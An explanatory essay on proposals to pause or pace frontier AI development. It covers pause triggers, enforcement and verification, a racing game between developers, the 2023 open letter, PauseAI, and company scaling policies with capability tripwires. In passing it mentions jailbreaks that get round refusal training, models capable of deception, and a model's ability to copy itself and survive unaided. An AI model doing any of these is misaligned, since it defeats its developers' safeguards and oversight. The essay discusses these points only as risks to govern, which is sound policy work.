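# When to pause AI development, and who would have to agree

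## What a proposal to pause AI has to specify

A proposal to pause AI asks the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or the governments that regulate them, to halt some of that work for a time or until some condition is met. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), the researcher Katja Grace wrote that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. By late 2026, the policy analyst Anton Leicht described a fragile consensus in Washington and San Francisco that the most advanced AI development should perhaps go more slowly, but he complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what this would mean in practice.

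Whether a pause would help depends a good deal on its terms. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky guessed that a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn, had spotty enforcement, and had no effect on hardware or algorithms. He did not oppose pausing in general.

### Pause, pacing, conditional commitment, ban

A pause in the strict sense halts some defined part of AI development, for a fixed time or until a condition holds. Pacing slows AI progress without halting it. Leicht describes pacing as moving faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Eli Lifland, 2026) defines pacing more broadly, as any intervention that delays when AI reaches a given level of capability. Under that definition, a pause would be the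 extreme case of pacing.

Under a conditional commitment, development continues for now, but a company or government promises to halt it if a stated event occurs, such as a model proving able to help a novice build a biological weapon. A ban forbids an activity and sets no end date. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to resume. He prefers a moratorium. If the parties cannot agree on what to do next, development restarts after a pause but remains stopped under a moratorium.

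People who favour one of these measures may oppose another. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for pacing but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. The commitment therefore depends only on the company's own belief. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown from there.

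### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. To train it, a company runs text and other data through the network while computer chips adjust the values step by step until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, complete about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A run of that size needs large buildings and a heavy power supply, so outsiders have some chance of finding it, which makes compute attractive to regulate.

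Algorithmic progress is harder to stop, and it lets a company reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a rule caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP while the efficiency of the methods triples every year. After two years, a legal run could achieve what once took 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Lifland warns of a related effect, a "software overhang". If a pause delays only the training runs, researchers will keep accumulating better methods, and progress will jump when training resumes. Rivals may steal the improvements in the meantime.

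AI systems also do part of the research themselves, so a better model can speed up the work on its more capable successor. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in the extreme case it happens without people. Leicht borrows the term "strong recursion" for the version that leads to runaway progress. He thinks a weaker version, in which AI-assisted research advances faster than institutions can respond, might be reason enough for pacing.

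An AI company divides its chips between its own work and its paying customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains its proposal with an example in which a company uses 64% of its compute for research on new capabilities and 19% to serve customers. A pause could therefore leave every data centre running and change only what the chips are used for.

### Five questions

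A proposal to pause AI has to specify what triggers the pause, which activities stop, who must take part, who makes decisions and checks compliance, and what ends the pause.

A trigger for a pause can be a date, a measurement or an event. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, 2026) suggests substantial evidence of catastrophic risk, social instability from mass unemployment, or the start of a runaway acceleration in AI software. Each is a fair reason to act, but none is yet a usable trigger, because officials would still have to agree on how much evidence counts as substantial and how much unemployment counts as mass unemployment.

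A proposal has to specify which activity would stop, because the wrong choice can defeat the purpose of the pause. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres, which Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* treats as one version of a pause. A halt to construction would not by itself affect existing data centres, and a halt to public releases would not stop research inside the companies. One commenter on Katja Grace's post *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) called a halt to releases "in many ways worse than useless". Another judged it roughly neutral, but thought it would greatly reduce outside scrutiny of the systems that companies keep for themselves.

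A pause needs agreement only from the actors whose refusal would defeat it. It also needs a person or body to decide whether the trigger has been met and check that the participants have stopped, with some power over them. The political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) makes this last point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei had compared the monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to bank supervision, and Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them.

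The condition for ending a pause may be a date, a vote or a standard of evidence. One possible standard is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

A proposal to pause AI has to specify who judges whether the trigger has been met. Suppose five companies own nearly all the chips fit for frontier training, and all five sign an agreement that specifies everything except a judge. They will halt every training run above 10^27 FLOP on the day that any model can do a month of an AI researcher's work unaided, and they will resume after twelve months. Then one company's new model finishes some month-long projects and fails at others. That company, which has the fullest test results and the most to lose by stopping, reports that its model falls short of the threshold. A rival disagrees. Both can cite the text, and nobody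 has the authority to rule between them, so training continues. In a June 2026 statement, Anthropic listed a judge, along with a trigger and an end, among the things a credible pause needs.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht sorts pacing into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, above all compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates require developers to meet standards before they go further. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks sustainable pacing would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are the most popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though Leicht suspects companies could also game them fairly easily.

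*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) works out four options for American regulation that illustrate these types. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. This is an input limit that leaves none for anything else. A milder option reserves, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and outputs the company must publish, which leaves 5% for everything else. The government would also measure the capabilities of new models and adjust the shares accordingly. The scheme then starts to work as a speed limit, because measured progress determines how tight the restriction is.

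Another option restricts which AI models companies can use for research, allowing only those that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The fourth is a safety gate, in which independent assessors estimate the danger and the law sets a maximum, such as "less than 1% existential risk per month". A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues consider this option ideal if well run, but they concede that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or botch it.

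The five questions apply differently to each type. An input limit can begin on a fixed date, but compliance is hard to check. A safety gate has its own trigger and exit condition, since development halts when the developer fails the standard and resumes when it passes. Lifland adds that a gate also needs verification, because a developer that fails has to stop training and somebody must be able to confirm that all its data centres have stopped. A speed limit needs a measure of progress that everybody accepts.

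### Stopping too early and stopping too late

If a pause comes too early, researchers will spend it studying systems too weak to show the faults that worry them, and a public that has put up with it and seen no disaster may refuse a second request. If it comes too late, the chance to act will have passed. Leicht notes that passing a law can already take longer than a generation of models lasts. Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every four months and that a government needs eight months to shut down the chips after an alarming test result. The ability will have quadrupled by then, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the level the government fears. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models the choice of moment formally.

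Grace lists the usual arguments for pausing later and doubts all of them. They are that researchers would have better AI to help them, that political willingness to pause is limited and should be saved, that an uneventful pause would provoke a backlash, and that present models are not dangerous. She argues that nobody can stop at the precise second when stopping becomes important, and that some models already seem somewhat dangerous. She also expects that a first pause would make a second one easier, because it would put the means of pausing in place and show people that stopping is possible.

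That last claim is her weakest, or at least her least tested. Some commenters thought the Covid lockdowns had left people less willing to accept such measures again, and one gave about even odds that an early pause makes a later one more likely. Her point about reaction time is stronger, but it depends on who has to take part. One commenter thought the US government could quickly achieve most of a pause by telling the big American companies to stop and working out the details afterwards. An agreement among several countries needs negotiations, probably more than one round, and might then take effect only after a delay. Waiting for clear danger is therefore more plausible for a domestic pause than for an international one.

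A proposal also has to specify how to use the delay. felipecalerof argues that a pause does not maximise the time available in the critical range of capabilities, where systems are strong enough to matter, and proposes restrictions that vary with the situation. Slower progress through that range gives researchers more time with the systems they most need to study, while a twelve-month pause before it does not.

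### Why neither developer slows alone

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or to race. The numbers below are invented, and at first only their ranking matters. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather slow together (3 each) than race together (1 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by slowing together.

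Now suppose they agree to slow down, and each has a probability p of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing again itself. An undetected cheater gets 4, and one who is caught gets 1, because both then race. Cheating yields 4 − 3p on average and honesty yields 3, so honesty is the better choice once p exceeds one third, and verification need not be perfect. A penalty lowers the required probability. If a government takes another 2 from every cheater it catches, cheating yields 4 − 5p on average, and any p above one fifth is enough. But if the rival cannot respond and nobody imposes a penalty, the cheater keeps the 4 however good the monitoring is, which is Karpf's complaint in another form.

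Even good verification does not make anyone sign an agreement, because if A expects B to race regardless, A should race too. The temptation to cheat also depends on how dangerous the developers think the race is. A developer who believes that even the winner is likely to lose control of its AI might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then be willing to slow down if it thought the other developer was at least as likely to slow down as to race, and verification would mainly reassure it that the other was slowing down.

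According to Lifland, the checking requires auditors to confirm that the chips they can see are doing the work the company reports and that there are no other chips. Ord's suggestions for agreements between states include physical inspections, matched cuts in computing power, and chips that report their location.

With more than two players, one that stays out can undermine an agreement to pause. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that if only the United States paused, compute, capital and talent would move elsewhere, and that a single country outside a treaty could become the industry's new home. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply from the same year, reads him as treating a pause like a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures. Lifland and colleagues dispute the premise that rivals would carry on as before, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal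 American algorithms, so slowing American development would slow them too.

Whether a pause can work without a particular developer depends on how far behind that developer is and how long the pause lasts. A developer two years behind would not defeat a six-month pause by staying out, but it would defeat a five-year one. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that China would probably have to take part.

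## The 2023 letter and other calls to stop at once

The best-known call to pause AI asked for far less than the years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, eight days earlier.

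### What the letter asked for

The signatories wanted the halt to begin "immediately", so the trigger was the date of the letter. They justified the timing by citing OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of their compute. They said this point had come. They based that claim on a general judgement that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks and that the laboratories were in an uncontrolled race, not on any particular measurement or event.

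The halt would have covered only large training runs. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, and every laboratory could have kept looking for better methods, so the software overhang that Lifland warns of would have built up for six months. The signatories wanted "all key actors" to take part. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, described these as a very small pool of developers.

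The letter also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", but it contains no method of verification. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter does not specify which governments, or how long they should wait.

The letter also leaves unclear when training could have resumed. It called for a pause of at least six months, during which laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. Any system that followed them was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the letter did not make resumption depend on this. A laboratory that stopped in March could have started again in late September, before anyone had written a protocol, and still have done what the signatories asked.

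### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

The rule had to apply before training began. At that point a developer knows how many chips it will use and for how long, but it finds out what the model can do by testing it after training.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, shortly after the training run started. OpenAI trained much smaller models, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve to their results. The curve has the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove.

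A low loss does not mean that a model has a dangerous ability, though. If b is −0.05 (an invented value), ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, but nobody can tell from that figure whether the model will be able to break into a computer network. OpenAI wrote only that it could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance this way. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, made a similar point in *The Pause Letter* (2024), writing that the engineers who build these systems know that the next generation will be more capable but do not know what it will be able to do. This is a good argument for caution, but also against a rule whose threshold is a level of ability.

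The Institute suggested using compute as a proxy. It said a pause "could, for example" apply to training runs above some threshold, but did not propose a number. The obvious threshold was the compute used to train GPT-4, but OpenAI had not published that figure, so a rival laboratory in 2023 could not have known for certain whether its next run would exceed it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the figure at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision.

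### What the six months were for

The Institute hoped that the companies would stop racing and use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It believed that they would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The letter also listed work for governments, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The Institute conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

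That concession is hard to reconcile with the Institute's answer on whether other countries would catch up, which was that six months was not long enough for that. A pause short enough to be safe from rivals was also too short for the work it was meant to make possible. The Institute defended the pause by saying it would help channel political will. The blogger thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, likewise valued the six months almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent, and expected very little effect on the pace of progress. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, came close to agreeing when he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

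### Who signed, who refused, and what developers did

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised the Institute's staff on the text and signed it. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Someone added false names after the text leaked early, and the Institute tightened its checks. Its list of prominent signatories includes the chief executive of Stability AI and three research scientists at Google's DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

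Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the letter signed this statement, which did not call for a halt to any work.

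The linguist Emily Bender thought the signatories had the wrong danger in mind, although she is an author of the first paper in the letter's references. She accused its writers of "unhinged A.I. hype", as Fortune (2023) reported, and wanted policymakers to look at how people use the technology to concentrate power. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" that had damaged its writers' credibility with developers, whose cooperation they needed.

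In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). In May, he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start within six months, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported. If OpenAI kept to that, it held off its next flagship model throughout the proposed pause, even though it rejected the pause. But no outsider verified this, rivals did not match it, and OpenAI kept extending GPT-4. Google, meanwhile, was preparing its Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than twice GPT-4's total. Based on the public figures, a pause would have held back Google more than OpenAI, whose model was the benchmark.

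Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date, according to state business records found by Verdict. Silicon Republic relayed a report that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Of the models whose training compute Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025, his company's Grok-3 had used the most, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. This may be hypocrisy, but a developer who preferred that everyone slow down and expected everyone to race would behave the same way.

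Gizmodo judged in October 2023 that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". By then the Future of Life Institute's demand had changed from a six-month pause to a safety requirement. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for licences to deploy powerful systems, which developers would receive only after proving them safe. The Decoder reported Tegmark as saying that agreeing on safety standards "will naturally cause the pause".

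### Whether 2023 was too early

Anthropic's chief executive has argued that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay in favour of slowing down, he wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time (Amodei, 2026). The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He thought that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn a great deal about what can go wrong from the models of 2026, and he believes that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

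The analogy with bacteria works for alignment research, but it is less fair to the letter, whose signatories mostly wanted rules and institutions. Regulators, auditors and a register of large computing clusters take years to set up, and setting them up doesn't require a deceptive model to study. Amodei's own plan relies on outside evaluators and coordination between governments, and both would be further along if work on them had begun in 2023. Still, much of that work did not require a halt. Aguirre recorded that within a year, while training continued, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. Also, no one in 2023 knew how to show that a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

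A different reply is that nobody knew in 2023 how much time was left. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI cites Russell for the principle that, when a deadline is uncertain, one should act as if the shortest deadline were the true one. The group adds that going from protests to a working treaty could take many years, and that the longer people wait, the more money will go into lobbying against a pause.

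Russell's principle is much stronger if a pause can be repeated, and Grace and her commenters disagreed about whether it can. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives within two years and a 90% chance that it takes ten. An immediate pause prevents a catastrophe in the first case and only delays benefits in the second. It is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as the delay, which it surely would be. But if the public will accept only one pause, using it now leaves none for the more likely case, in which the catastrophe comes later, so either choice risks the same loss.

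A planner who follows Russell's principle will also want to stop at once in almost any year if the range of plausible deadlines is wide, because the shortest is always close. Toby Ord, for example, told Wiblin in August 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, but that he could not rule it out within nine months. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord treats the problem as choosing a portfolio of work, some of which can suit an early arrival and some a late one. On that view, PauseAI's point about slow treaties is a good reason to have begun negotiating in 2023, but a weaker reason to have halted training that year.

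### PauseAI's pause without a date

PauseAI rejects the six-month limit. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, it asks for a halt to training any system that outperforms GPT-4, lasting until people can build such systems safely and control them democratically (PauseAI, 2024). It wants the United States to start at once, since nearly all the leading companies are there. But it does not expect any country to hold back alone for long, so its main demand is a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. The French group Pause IA made the same demand when it called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*).

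PauseAI defines "more powerful than GPT-4". A model counts if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable values in the network), if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An inspector could check the first two conditions. The third is meant to cover small models trained with better methods, but PauseAI admits that it is tricky to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict before training.

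The compute threshold is lower than the name suggests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 would have exceeded it, and that 33 publicly known models had done so by mid-2025. Some of them are shown here.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
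| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |

A company that wanted to train a successor to any of these would need permission from a new international agency, which PauseAI models on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would also approve deployments and license training runs above a much lower threshold. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, fewer than the 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. To find secret projects, the parties would track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centres and reward whistleblowers. States that broke the treaty would face economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, perhaps military intervention.

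PauseAI describes the condition for ending the pause in several ways that are not equivalent. In its paper on risks, it writes that the pause should last until there is "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, and a few paragraphs later that development should resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Researchers might reach a consensus without a proof. They might also find that no proof is possible, in which case PauseAI would never allow the training. In practice, the agency might matter more than either phrase. If it can approve single training runs whose safety the developer can assure, the pause would end one run at a time, without anyone having to declare it over.

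### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter statement. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon among the other signatories, and the institute had counted 134,015 signatures by June 2026.

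The Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The difficulty with GPT-4 is worse here, because nobody can test whether a system meets this definition until it exists, and by then somebody has broken the prohibition. A company could also say, perhaps sincerely, that its next model will fall short of the definition. A working law would have to forbid something that inspectors can see beforehand, such as large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues take this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty they offer as one form the prohibition could take.

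The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell told the Institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The wording allows both readings, and whether it amounted to a ban in practice would depend on who certified that the conditions had been met and how strictly they did so.

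The text does not appoint anyone to judge whether its conditions have been met. A "broad scientific consensus" could mean a vote of a national academy, a survey of AI researchers, or the absence of prominent dissent. The researchers who know most about the newest systems tend to work for the companies that want to build the next ones, and including them in a survey would change the result. Public buy-in is easier to measure, through referendums or polls, but someone has to choose which countries to include, how to word the question and how large a majority to require. If the American public agreed and the Indian public did not, the text would not settle whether the prohibition could end.

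The prohibition is a moratorium in Ord's sense, so it would stay in place if no one had the job of judging when to end it. People who think superintelligence is likely to be fatal will accept that, and may even want it. Others will see the prohibition as a permanent ban.

Some campaigners do say who should judge the risks. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty under which AI safety institutes would determine when the risks had become unacceptable and a pause should begin. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) calls for a temporary pause until companies can prove to "independent evaluators" that their systems are safe, though it also says the pause should last until a global treaty has been drafted. Tegmark has compared what is needed to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. PauseAI's agency would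 be the most powerful of these bodies. All of them would still need a standard for what counts as proof that a system is safe.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Asked for a precedent, the Institute pointed to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. By 1973 researchers could insert this DNA into bacteria that would copy it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself. The Institute's summary, that scientists "had halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology", is too broad, because other work with the technique continued.

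Berg's group also arranged for the pause to end. They asked for an international meeting early the next year, and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the halt with safety rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and could withhold grants from institutions that broke them.

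The 1974 halt lasted about seven months, close to what the 2023 signatories wanted, and researchers appear to have kept to it. The comparison fails in several ways. A biologist could tell from the materials whether a planned experiment was on Berg's list, but an AI developer could not tell whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4. Some of the people who signed the 1974 letter had invented the technique and were giving up their own experiments, while the 2023 letter came mostly from people asking others to stop. The biologists who met at Asilomar could also match each hazard with a physical precaution, which let them say what would make an experiment acceptable. Nobody had a comparable list of precautions for a model whose abilities were unknown.

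The largest difference is money. Much of the American research on recombinant DNA depended on NIH funding, and the scientists who paused risked little more than publishing late. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who may leave if a rival moves ahead, and no single funder can discipline them all. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded companies either, but in 1976 the biotechnology industry had barely begun.

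## Company policies that promise to stop at a danger threshold

The biologists at Asilomar could match each hazard with a precaution. In September 2023, six months after the open letter, Anthropic tried something similar for AI in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections, modelled on the biosafety levels that require stronger containment for more dangerous organisms. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that by December 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

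These policies consist of conditional promises, which Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous ability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company promises to delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. A company that has the safeguards ready in time therefore never has to stop. Karnofsky argues that such commitments let companies plan ahead for serious risks "without slowing development of new technology unnecessarily".

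### Choosing a tripwire

Karnofsky calls the ability that sets off such a commitment a tripwire, and he proposes five criteria for a good one. A model with the ability should plausibly put society at extra risk if its developer released it widely without special protection. That protection should be difficult to build, because a company can adopt an easy fix at once without a commitment. The possible damage should be very large, with either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the ability should be specific enough to guide the design of a decisive test, and models should be likely to gain the ability fairly soon.

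He offers six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes. Two more concern cyberattacks. The other two are the ability to make professional persuasion much cheaper and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

In the novice case, a model can advise a non-expert on making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The threat is plausible because one model can advise many people at once, including some who could never have recruited an expert. Misuse is hard to prevent because users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get round a model's training to refuse, and because a thief who copies the model can remove its restrictions. Past events of comparable severity have cost from tens of billions to trillions of dollars.

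Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval" as the decisive test, meaning the hardest relevant evaluation that anyone could run in practice. In this case, the model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. That is slow and expensive, so a company would mostly use cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires, such as answering questions about such weapons. A model that fails one of these tests would presumably fail the limit eval, so the company can rule out the danger. A model that passes may still be unable to guide an amateur, and the company would need a harder test to find out. Even a model that passes the limit eval might make no difference outside the laboratory, but Karnofsky thinks the company should then act as though the danger were real, because no practical test remains that could show otherwise.

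In principle, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, and Karnofsky counts the delay of AI's benefits as part of that cost. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance per year of a $100 billion attack, and better safeguards would remove nearly all of that risk. The safeguards would be worth nearly $1 billion a year, so delaying the model to install them is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. He admits that nobody can estimate such probabilities rigorously. He also leaves aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, so his criteria help a company decide where to set a threshold but do not settle who declares that a model has crossed it.

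### When each policy requires a halt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a delay in two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing. The requirement applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

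The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities High or Critical and sets a different requirement for each rating. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels."

| Policy | Trigger | What stops | What ends the halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Development and deployment, as needed | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of a significant lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
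| Anthropic, when competitors are safe | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that risk is contained, while Anthropic's own protection is weaker | Development and deployment, as needed | Anthropic matches its competitors' protection | The same two people |
| OpenAI, High | A model reaches the High level | Deployment | Sufficient safeguards | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
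| OpenAI, Critical | A model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Further development | OpenAI specifies the safeguards and puts them in place | Company leadership, with the same advice |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | General release, and for research automation also large-scale internal use | An adequate safety case | A governance body within the company |

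Anthropic's two commitments don't cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic and a rival both have highly capable models and the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic may then continue, because one commitment applies only if it is alone in front and the other only if its competitors are all safe. A delay that has already begun also ends if a rival catches up, however dangerous Anthropic's own model remains. In the two-developer game, this policy amounts to slowing if the other developer slows or if there is no other developer. That is sensible if each developer can see what the other is doing, but Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

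OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest of the three as written, because it applies to development and does not depend on anyone else. But another clause weakens it by letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's rule applies to the use of a model rather than its training, so the company could keep training a model it was not yet permitted to release.

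All three companies judge their own compliance. But if Anthropic justifies continuing largely by arguing that competitors would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the decision.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The 2023 version was much blunter. According to the wording PC Gamer quoted, the safety levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" of stronger models whenever scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures, with no condition about competitors.

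In October 2024, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened its testing requirements. It stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which had automatically triggered stricter protections, now led to more evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the standard had to withstand.

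The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as one that set levels of capability, matched them with required mitigations, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those mitigations in place. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported, and Firstpost relayed a company statement that also blamed the lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues on safety grounds that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

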